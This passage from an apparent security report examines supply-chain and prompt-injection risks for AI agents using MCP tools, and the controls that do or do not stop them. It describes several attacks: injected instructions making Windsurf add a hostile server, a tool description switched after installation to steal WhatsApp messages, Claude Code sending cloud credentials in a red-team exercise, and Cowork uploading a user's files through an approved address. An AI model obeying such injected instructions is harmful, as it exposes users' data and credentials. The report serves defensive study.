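GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The episode therefore shows what one compromise could have reached, whereas attackers actually used the Drift tokens.

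### A risky default in shared code

Companies that avoid shared hosts may still depend on shared code. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported what the firm considers a critical vulnerability in MCP's official development kits. The dispute that followed is about whether it is a vulnerability and who should fix it.

A host talks to a local MCP server through a transport called stdio. The host has to start the server first, so its configuration contains a command to start it. The development kit runs that command without checking what it does. If the command does not start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but by then the command has run.

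This is harmless when the company's own developers write the command, but dangerous when an application lets outsiders supply it, for example through a web settings page. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how LangChain's MCP adapter and the FastMCP library pass the configuration along unchanged, so applications built on them do the same. OX ran commands on six live platforms. It also found more than 915 publicly reachable installations of LangFlow, an AI application builder whose settings page accepted such commands without a login. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could make the agent add a hostile server to its own configuration, and the command ran without further action from the user.

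According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, saying that the design is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic's only visible action was to update its security guidance, which now recommends using these adapters with caution. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes LangChain and FastMCP as replying that applications must check untrusted input and that stdio is meant to start programs.

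The MCP project's documentation supports this position. Its best practices page states that stdio "is not inherently vulnerable", and a copy of the Model Context Protocol security policy says that a malicious local server can already run code because the user has started it. On this view, checking the command would not protect users who had chosen to run a hostile server.

That argument is sound for the invoice agent, whose developers wrote its configuration themselves. It is less convincing for OX's main examples, where a stranger supplied the command and the owner had not chosen to run anything. OX lists ten affected products, so developers make this mistake repeatedly, and a safer default in the shared kit would have reached all ten at once. OX's list shows patches for only three.

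A safer default may be harder to design than OX suggests. OX proposes an allowlist of commands, but Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already had one, and OX got around it by having a permitted program run a different program. An effective list would have to fix the whole command, including its arguments. OX also proposes a setting that developers must switch on before the kit accepts arbitrary commands, which would at least make the danger visible to them.

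The figures in OX's headline show how widely the code is distributed more than how many companies are at risk. Most of the 150 million downloads presumably went to people whose applications never accept a command from an outsider, and 200,000 is an upper estimate. The report also advertises software that OX sells to detect this coding pattern. The 915 LangFlow installations are better evidence, because OX found them on the open internet. A company that has configured its own agents carefully could still be affected if the firm that provides its converter runs one of these installations.

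### Forty tools with a 1% risk each

Even a small risk per tool adds up. Suppose a company's agents use 40 tools, each with a 1% chance of compromise in a given year, and that the compromises are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely. A single tool gets through the year safely with probability 0.99. All 40 do so with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, which is about 0.67. The chance of at least one compromise is the remainder:

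1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

With only the invoice agent's three tools it would be about 3%, and with 100 tools about 63%.

The 1% is an assumption made for the arithmetic, not a measurement. The nearest figure comes from Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, which estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of more than 19,000 MCP code repositories contain exploitable flaws. But attackers may never target most of those flaws, an attacker with a stolen publishing key can make a sound tool malicious, and companies don't pick their tools at random. The true yearly rate could be well above or below 1%.

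The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A flaw like Smithery's could expose all 40 tools together if they run on one hosting service. A single bad release of a library they all use could do the same, as happened to the many programs that depended on LiteLLM.

Suppose that the tools carry no risk of their own and that the only danger is a 1% chance each year that somebody compromises the shared host. The chance of at least one compromised tool falls from 33% to 1%, but a compromise now affects all 40 tools, so the average number of compromised tools per year is still 0.4. With independent tools, a bad year usually means one compromised tool, and the chance of losing all 40 is too small to plan for, whereas with the shared host it is 1 in 100.

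Real tools carry both their own risks and the risk of a shared host. If each tool has a 1% chance of being compromised on its own and the host adds another 1%, the chance of at least one compromise rises only from 33.1% to 33.8%. A company that tracked only this number would hardly notice the host, although the host accounts for practically all of the risk of every tool being compromised at once. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to exposure unless the company also records which of them share a host, a library or a credential.

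### Whether hostile instructions spread between agents

So far, the damage has stayed with the agents that use the compromised tool. In the Viral Agent Loop that Yang and colleagues describe, the damage would spread beyond them because each agent passes the hostile text to the next.

In the invoice agent's company, the converter might return text with an instruction to copy a certain passage into the notes on every supplier. A reporting agent reads those notes on Monday and repeats the passage in its summary. A purchasing agent reads the summary and adds the passage to its emails to suppliers, some of whom have agents of their own. For the passage to keep spreading, each agent has to read it, follow it, reproduce it accurately and have somewhere to put it.

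Researchers have shown that this can work in a laboratory. The best-known example is Morris II, a worm that researchers built and tested on AI email assistants, which Mostafavi (2026) includes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of threats and defences. Other experiments concern only one part of the process. In one that Yang and colleagues cite, poisoning 0.1% of the documents an AI system consults made attacks on chosen questions succeed 70% of the time. In another, attackers used ordinary queries to plant malicious records in an agent's long-term memory, with an average success rate of 76.8%. Both results suggest that hostile text could remain in a shared store until another agent reads it, but they don't show that the second agent would pass it on.

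There is much less evidence from real attacks, and Li and colleagues found no documented case involving skills. The North Korean group's backdoor did spread between machines, but it did so through Claude Code settings that software ran automatically, so it did not rely on one agent influencing another.

Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each infected agent infects. If an agent's output reaches five others and each has a 10% chance of following the worm's instructions and passing them on, the average is 0.5 and the outbreak soon dies out. At 40%, the average is 2 and the outbreak grows. These percentages are invented, but models differ so widely in how often they follow hostile instructions that either could be realistic. Those differences protect a company less if all its agents run on the same model, because wording that works on one agent will probably work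 on the rest.

A single step to a more powerful agent can be enough for an attacker, who may not need a worm. Yang and colleagues cite research on groups of agents in which a component with few privileges could trigger tools reserved for a more privileged one. The company with the narrow invoice agent may have this weakness without realising it. If a separate payment agent reads the draft entries and trusts the notes attached to them, the hostile converter can indirectly reach the bank account, even though the invoice agent has no permission to pay anyone.

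## Defences and what each one checks

A company can ask five things about the converter that its invoice agent uses: who made it, whether it is still the version the company reviewed, whether the company allows it in this agent, what it can do there, and what it has done. Each control below helps answer only one or two of these questions, so a converter can pass a sound check and still steal invoices.

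### Who made the component

Provenance records the source code and build process that produced a file, whereas a signature identifies only the publisher. When a service builds a package for npm, it can give the job a short-lived token that identifies the project and its workflow (the automated steps that make up a release). The signing service Sigstore accepts the token as proof of identity, and npm publishes the signed record with the package.

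The company's software can then refuse any package whose record doesn't name the expected repository, which works well against impostors. The developer who copied Postmark's server could not have produced a record that named Postmark's repository. But the company has to know which repository to expect, because an impostor can get a valid record for their own repository.

In May 2026, attackers got malicious packages through this check. In about six minutes, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries. VentureBeat reports that the campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to 172 packages on npm and PyPI within 48 hours. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls it the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

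The provenance was indeed valid. SLSA (2026), the project behind a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering, describes the attack in three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's public repository. One of its automated workflows ran the proposed code with the repository's own privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of files that TanStack's release workflow later reused.
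3. When the release workflow ran, the altered files took its identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

The resulting records were accurate. The packages did come from TanStack's repository, its usual release workflow and GitHub's build machines, so a customer who compared the records with the expected values would have accepted them.

Several reports said the provenance met Build Level 3 of the SLSA framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* attributes this claim to the security firm StepSecurity, and VentureBeat repeats it. The SLSA project says the claim is wrong because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache and that no build can access the signing secrets. The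 SLSA project is defending its own standard, but its correction is convincing because the Level 3 requirements rule out what the attackers did in the second and third steps.

Even Level 3 would not show that a publisher means well. The developer of postmark-mcp could have built version 1.0.16, which copied its users' mail, on a fully isolated service, and the record would have correctly identified him as the package's source.

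Independent rebuilding covers part of this gap. Someone other than the publisher builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the result with the published file. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would have differed from the published files because it would have lacked the malicious code that came from the poisoned cache. Rebuilding would not have exposed the altered Amazon Q extension, because the attacker had put the malicious code in the public source.

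The publisher can also notice signs of an attack that its customers cannot see. Both TanStack workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

### Whether it is still what the company reviewed

Pinning keeps the installable converter at the reviewed version only if the software checks the hash. The agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not check it. The pin also has to cover the packages the converter depends on, as the LiteLLM attack showed.

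The company can treat tool descriptions in the same way. The host hashes the tool list when somebody approves it, compares the hash each time it fetches the list, and blocks a changed tool until somebody approves it again. Many products lack this step. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone's approval. It cites a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The hostile description got the agent to hand over WhatsApp messages from a separate, trusted server. Requiring renewed approval would have given the user a chance to catch the switch, if the host displayed the whole description.

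For a hosted converter, the company can pin the description but not the code. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory, and companies should treat remote tools from elsewhere as untrusted and run them on fake data first. The advice is sensible, but a test with fake data would probably miss a converter that alters only large invoices from one customer.

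Pinning also keeps known flaws in place until somebody approves an update. *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), an article by the access-control software vendor Pomerium, reports that Anthropic recommends automatic updates for infrastructure wherever a company can tolerate an outage caused by a bad update. Anthropic reasons that attackers now exploit published flaws so fast that delay has become the main risk. Signed updates from a trusted supplier should not have to wait for approval. The OWASP draft of ASI04, by contrast, calls for strict pinning.

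TanStack's malicious releases would have met Anthropic's condition because they carried valid signatures from a supplier that many companies trusted. Infrastructure and agent tools may need different rules. A company could install urgent security fixes at once but wait a few days before installing any other new release of the converter. The bad LiteLLM release stayed on PyPI for only three hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided it. But waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem first, and it offers little protection against code that stays inactive for a month.

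### Whether the company allows it

The company can't decide which tools to allow until it knows which ones it has. The NSA recommends an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with versions, patch history and known problems. It also recommends scanning the network regularly for unapproved servers and comparing each scan with the last, because a server may move to a different port. A network scan can miss the second converter on the accountant's laptop if it runs entirely on the laptop or on its supplier's machines.

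A private registry holds a company's own copies of approved packages, and the company's machines install from there instead of from npm or a public marketplace. This is a good defence against packages with lookalike names or names that models invent, because neither would be in the registry. But somebody has to decide which packages to approve. Marketplace scanners have missed malicious skills, so a clean scan is not enough reason to approve a skill.

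An allowlist states which servers or tools an agent may use. A gateway between the company's agents and their tools can enforce the list by checking each call and blocking any that isn't allowed. A gateway is easier to install than software on every laptop, but Li, Hu and colleagues, who built Uber's monitoring system ADR, chose not to rely on one because it receives a tool call without the user's request or the agent's reasoning, so it may be unable to tell whether the call makes sense. The NSA describes security proxies designed for MCP as still maturing and advises caution when they handle sensitive data. A gateway also has no effect on traffic that bypasses it.

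### What it can do

If all these checks fail and the invoice agent starts following the converter's hostile instructions, the damage depends on the agent's credentials, its access to the machine and where it can send data.

An agent using short-lived credentials requests a token for one job, and the token expires soon afterwards. According to Pomerium, permanent API keys no longer meet even the minimum standard in Anthropic's guide, which classes changing them regularly as a known gap. VentureBeat reports that TanStack was already publishing with short-lived tokens, but they did little to protect it because the attackers' code took the token while the release was running and used it immediately.

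Isolation restricts what a program can reach on the machine. For example, the operating system can let the converter read one folder of scans and deny it everything else. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because a person no longer had to approve actions that were harmless within those limits. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

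A sandbox protects only against what runs inside it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs the code it writes in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. Local MCP servers used to run there too, but Anthropic moved them out because they broke when the virtual machine changed and some needed to work with other programs on the computer. A malicious local converter would therefore have the same access as any other program the user installs. A company cannot isolate a hosted converter. The virtual machine also keeps out the company's own security software. Administrators can export logs afterwards but can't watch the agent's work as it happens.

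Limits on outbound traffic specify where data may go. In February 2026, as part of an exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a hostile prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. The company's safeguards in the model check for departures from what the user wants, but here the request came from the user. Blocking unknown destinations would have stopped the transfer regardless of the model's judgement. Denying the agent access to the folder with the credentials would also have stopped it.

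Such a block has a weakness, which outside researchers demonstrated on Cowork. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the approved list. The agent used the attacker's key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the filter allowed it because the address was approved. Anthropic now allows these requests only if they carry the token issued for that session. It concluded that approving an address permits everything an agent can do there, including things nobody anticipated.

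The invoice agent has the same problem with the mail server, which has to be on any list of approved destinations. A more precise rule inside the mail tool would allow payment confirmations to go only to addresses already in the supplier database, so a hostile description could not add an attacker's archive address. An outside package like postmark-mcp could still break that rule, so the company would have to enforce it on its own mail server.

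### What it did

The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. It notes that many MCP products record very little or nothing. Even a full record of the agent's calls would not have exposed postmark-mcp, since the agent's call named the right recipient. The blind copy would have appeared only in the mail service's records, so an investigator would need those as well as the agent's.

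Since a successful attack may leave only authorised calls in the log, Anthropic recommends inspecting tool results before the model reads them, with a small, fast model if necessary. This inspection takes time and will miss some attacks, as will the main model's own defences. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt their wording over 100 attempts.

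After an attack, a company has to isolate the affected machine before revoking the stolen credentials. The security firm Wiz found that the Mini Shai-Hulud malware could erase the user's home folder if somebody revoked the tokens while the machine was still connected, according to VentureBeat.

It also has to find every credential. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit on the day of the TanStack attack and has published a review of its response. Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware* reports that Grafana replaced its tokens but missed one, which attackers used to copy private repositories. Investigators hired by Grafana found no evidence that anyone had altered the software it delivers to customers. An inventory of tools is more useful in such a case if it also lists the credentials each tool holds.

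### ADR at Uber

ADR is the best-documented attempt to detect attacks on agents across a large company. By the time of the paper, Uber had run it for over ten months, on more than 7,200 machines and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. A small program on each employee's MacBook reads coding agents' session files to reconstruct what the user asked, how the agent reasoned and which tools it called. One language model quickly screens each session, and a second, more expensive model investigates anything suspicious. The second model can look up the company's policies, known attack techniques and the source code of the tools involved.

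Li and colleagues tested ADR and three other detectors on a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. They wrote the benchmark themselves and adapted the other detectors to it.

| Detector | Attacks detected, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 |

ADR clearly did best, but it had an advantage because it could look up attack techniques in the same framework that the researchers had used to design the malicious tasks. The gap was smaller on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection by other researchers. ADR detected all 38 attacks and ALRPHFS detected 32, each with three false alarms in 55 harmless tasks.

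ADR missed 14 attacks, including four of the five that abused permissions, in which an agent does something harmful that it is allowed to do. It caught all nine that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations. ADR therefore seems weakest where a confused deputy would cause the most trouble. Its detection rate fell from 67% to 57% when the researchers removed its access to source code, which a company usually would not have for a hosted converter.

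The lack of false alarms in 260 tasks also doesn't rule out frequent false alarms in daily use. If ADR wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless sessions, it would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 260 tasks. At 10,000 sessions a day, it would raise about 110 false alarms daily.

ADR's deployment at Uber gives a better idea of daily use. Security staff reviewed the alerts and judged 34% to be real problems and 49% false alarms. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. The false-alarm figure can't be compared directly with the benchmark because it is a share of alerts, not sessions, and the paper doesn't give the total number of alerts. Nobody knows how many attacks ADR missed, because finding out would require checking the sessions it didn't flag.

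Most of the real problems were passwords and keys that employees had accidentally shared outside the company. Other kinds of attack were extremely rare. The deployment therefore shows that ADR can run at this scale and find leaked credentials, but it offers little evidence about poisoned or hijacked tools. For those, Uber relied on exercises. In one of them, ADR traced an attack from instructions hidden in a Jira ticket to the theft of credentials.

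The program on each machine also runs only once an hour, and credentials had often left the company before anyone saw the alert. Uber therefore added a simple filter that checks each prompt for text that looks like a secret and blocks it before it reaches the model. Of the 212 suspected credentials the filter flagged, 206 (97.2%) were genuine. The paper does not report how many the filter missed.

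### Which control helps with which failure

The following table compares the controls. "Limits" means that the attack still happens but does less damage.

| Control | Lookalike tool | Tool hostile from the start | Hostile update to installed code | Hidden change on a remote server | Hostile text in a genuine tool's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or provenance | Stops it, if the company knows which publisher to expect | No effect | Stops only updates made outside the publisher's release process | No effect | No effect |
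| Pinning and renewed approval | No effect | No effect | Stops it until someone approves the update | No effect unless the description changes too | No effect |
| Private registry or allowlist | Stops it, if the reviewer spots the false name | Stops it, if the review finds the problem | Stops it until someone approves the update | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
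| Isolation | Limits, if the tool runs inside | Limits, if the tool runs inside | Limits, if the tool runs inside | No effect on the server | Limits what the agent can reach |
| Outbound limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect on data sent to the server itself | Limits |
| Logs and monitoring | May reveal it | May reveal it | May reveal it | May reveal harm done through other tools | May reveal it |

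Hidden changes on a remote server are the hardest to deal with. The company's only options are to send less data to the hosted converter or to run the installable version on its own machines, which the NSA recommends for private data.

Narrow credentials help in every column because they don't depend on anyone recognising the attack. They would be a good starting point for most companies, although they don't stop attacks on their own.

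### Official recommendations

The draft of OWASP's ASI04 covers most of these controls. It recommends that companies sign prompts and tool definitions as well as code, keep a software bill of materials for everything an agent uses while running, and check hashes and signatures throughout the run, not only at installation. A colleague should review every change to a prompt, as with source code. Agents that talk to one another should use mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, and should sign their messages. The draft also recommends planting poisoned components to test the defences. OWASP's separate list for MCP gives more conventional advice about pinning and signatures, and it warns about permissions that grow over time and unapproved servers.

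The NSA's recommendations, published in May 2026, overlap with much of OWASP's advice but focus more on the messages between agent and tool. The NSA recommends that software check every parameter against what the tool accepts and treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step. It also proposes signed messages with an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or send them again later. MCP does not provide this, and a company that uses the hosted converter could introduce it only if the converter firm also agreed to use it.

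For agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it credits to the Australian government's cyber security centre. The US standards institute NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Forkast reports that the initiative has no formal coordination with OWASP's work.

A rule written for one agent framework usually doesn't work in another. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* addresses this by defining hooks, points in an agent's loop where separate policy software can inspect what the agent is about to do and intervene. A company could write one rule about changes to suppliers' bank accounts and apply it to every agent that supports the standard. Zenity developed the standard, launched it in May 2026 and later donated it to OWASP, according to Forkast. The launch announcement on Business Wire describes it as open source, with no single company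 in control.

It is less clear how much the Agent Control Standard can block today. According to a roadmap in a copy of its repository, the extensions that would let MCP and A2A deny or change an action are not due until the last planned version. Microsoft has also published an Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so buyers should ask which one a supplier means by "ACS support".

All of these recommendations and standards are voluntary for an ordinary company, and the evidence for them is thin. Neither the NSA's document nor OWASP's draft reports a test of whether organisations that follow the advice have fewer incidents. SLSA's claim about Level 3 follows logically from the standard's requirements, but nobody repeated the TanStack attack on a Level 3 service to check it. The measurements for ADR, Uber's filter and Claude Code's sandbox all come from the companies that built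 them.

### Security and autonomy

Cox thinks that much of this advice cannot work. She argues that tool allowlists, limited permissions and human review are either impossible for agents at scale or so strict that they take away the agent's autonomy, leaving the company with "just another software workflow". She is criticising Anthropic's guide to securing agents, which she regards as an attempt to avoid legal blame. She also mocks its suggestion that a security team should know within an hour if an agent has gone wrong, since an agent can do enormous damage in that time.

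Anthropic's own data on Claude Code is some of the best evidence for her view of human review. Users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but a person who expects to say yes is a weak safeguard against the rare harmful request. ADR collects data hourly, which also fits her complaint about speed.

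Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) assumes that an attacker has already got in. "Zero trust" is an older security approach in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's own network. The guide adds least agency, OWASP's term for limiting what each tool can do, how often and where. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of public notes on the guide, the guide's test for a control is whether it makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. An hourly email limit only slows down a patient attacker, whereas an agent without permission to send email cannot send any.

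*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* accepts the guide's engineering but objects that the guide names no authors or sources. Resilient Cyber points out that traditional zero trust assumes users and programs behave predictably, but agents do not.

The guide requires less human review than Cox's criticism suggests. Pomerium reports that the guide treats human approval as useful everywhere but essential only for consequential actions. OpenAI similarly advises companies to strengthen controls as the potential impact grows, and never to let untrusted text alone authorise a consequential action.

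Suppose the invoice agent handles 2,000 invoices a month, with five tool calls each, and 15 of the invoices give a new bank account. Reviewing all 10,000 calls for 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours, and the reviewer would stop reading long before the end. Checking only the 15 new accounts, at ten minutes each, would take two and a half hours. The agent would still read, convert and enter invoices without help, which is most of what the company wanted from it.

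Such an agent may already be close to an ordinary workflow, as Cox might reply, but a finance department that wants its invoices entered has little reason to care. Her claim that these controls are impossible at scale is too broad, since Uber monitors thousands of machines and sandboxes limit agents without anyone reviewing each step. Her argument is strong against human review of every action, which does fail at scale.

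It is also strong for agents whose tasks nobody can list in advance. A coding agent may need to run almost any command, and the travel agent that looks for its own tools would lose much of its value with a fixed allowlist. It can also be hard to tell which of these agents' actions are consequential. In the GitHub exploit, the agent read some files and opened a pull request, which are both routine actions for a programmer's assistant but caused harm in combination. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* makes the related criticism that a platform following the guide may identify an agent and the tools it may use, but must still determine whether a particular action belongs to its task. Companies using such agents may have to choose between a tighter sandbox and greater risk. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* recommends starting with a small group of users and extending access after watching what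 the agents do, which at least keeps the first mistakes small.

Approval of consequential actions also depends on what the approver sees. If the bookkeeper checks a new bank account against the text from the hostile converter, the numbers will match. She has to look at the original scan. She should also call the supplier on a number the company already had, because a criminal may have sent the invoice.
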